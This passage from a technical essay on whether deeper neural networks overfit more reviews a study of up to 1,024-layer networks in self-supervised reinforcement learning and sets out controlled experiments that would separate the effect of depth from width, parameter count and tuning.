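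A better test would be to train a deep model and a wide one with the same number of parameters for many passes over the same small collection of text, until the training loss falls well below the held-out loss. Comparing their held-out losses at the same training loss would show which shape overfits more.

### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and observing what happens. Networks for this kind of learning have typically had only two to five layers, and earlier attempts to make them deeper often helped little or even made results worse. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 1,024 layers in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, using residual connections and layer normalisation to keep training stable. Their simulated robots received no demonstrations or rewards and learned which actions lead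 to which later states.

The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that a robot spends near its goal. Networks with up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times higher than 4-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times higher in long mazes and more than 50 times higher on some tasks with a humanoid robot. Scores often jumped at particular depths. On one humanoid task, the score jumped again beyond 64 layers, and at 256 layers the robot learned to throw itself over a wall.

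More parameters cannot explain the whole benefit of depth. Wang and colleagues found that networks with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed networks with 4 layers of width 2,048 in all three environments where they compared the two. By their count, the 4-layer network has about 35 million parameters, while even a 32-layer network of width 256 has only about 2 million.

These experiments have no generalisation gap in the usual sense, because the agent collects new data as it learns. A better agent also reaches states that a worse one never sees, so networks of different depths train on different data. The results show that very deep networks can be trainable and useful, but not how they would behave on a fixed set of examples that they can memorise.

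### An experiment that would isolate depth

A decisive experiment would train networks on a grid of depths and widths, including networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. For example, fully connected networks with 8, 32 and 128 layers all have about 2.1 million weights if their widths are 512, 256 and 128. The deeper networks in this set are also narrower, so a larger generalization gap could come from their smaller width. Comparing networks of the same width but different depths would help separate the two effects. For convolutional networks, the size of the image patch that influences each output should also stay the same.

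All networks should reach the same training loss, and the comparison should be repeated at several values of that loss. The learning rate and its schedule need separate tuning at each depth, with the same number of attempts. Tuning the networks twice would be useful, once for the fastest fall in training loss and once for the lowest validation error. If deeper networks had a larger generalization gap only when tuned for speed, the cause would be the training method more than the depth.

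Training networks of different depths on several amounts of data would show whether a penalty for depth shrinks as n grows, as it should if overfitting causes it. A penalty caused by lost information about the input could also shrink with more data, so this test alone cannot distinguish the two causes. Training with different shares of wrong labels could help separate them. A penalty that grows with the share of wrong labels would point to harmful memorisation, while one that is already present with correct labels and hardly changes as wrong labels are added would point to a poor choice among the functions that fit. Measuring variance across separate training sets, as Yang and colleagues did, would provide a second check.

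Repeated runs are essential because the differences are small. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.16 points, as for the 110-layer ResNet, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.1 points. A true difference of 0.3 points would then usually be visible, but it could easily be missed with only one run of each network.

The experiments of Nichani and colleagues come closest for image classification. They cover many depths and several widths, with nearly zero training loss and three seeds, but use one learning-rate schedule and two amounts of data. Some of the networks are similar in size. A layer-by-layer count gives about 4.9 million parameters for a 10-layer network of width 64, 5.3 million for a 34-layer network of width 32, and 3.8 million for a 100-layer network of width 16. Nichani and colleagues analyse depth separately at each width and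 do not compare these networks with each other.

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra depth lowered test accuracy in networks that fit very small training sets perfectly, where overfitting should be easiest to see. The comparison in the *Index SLM Technical Report* matches parameters and computation most closely, but it covers only two depths and does not test what happens when a model is trained repeatedly on limited data.
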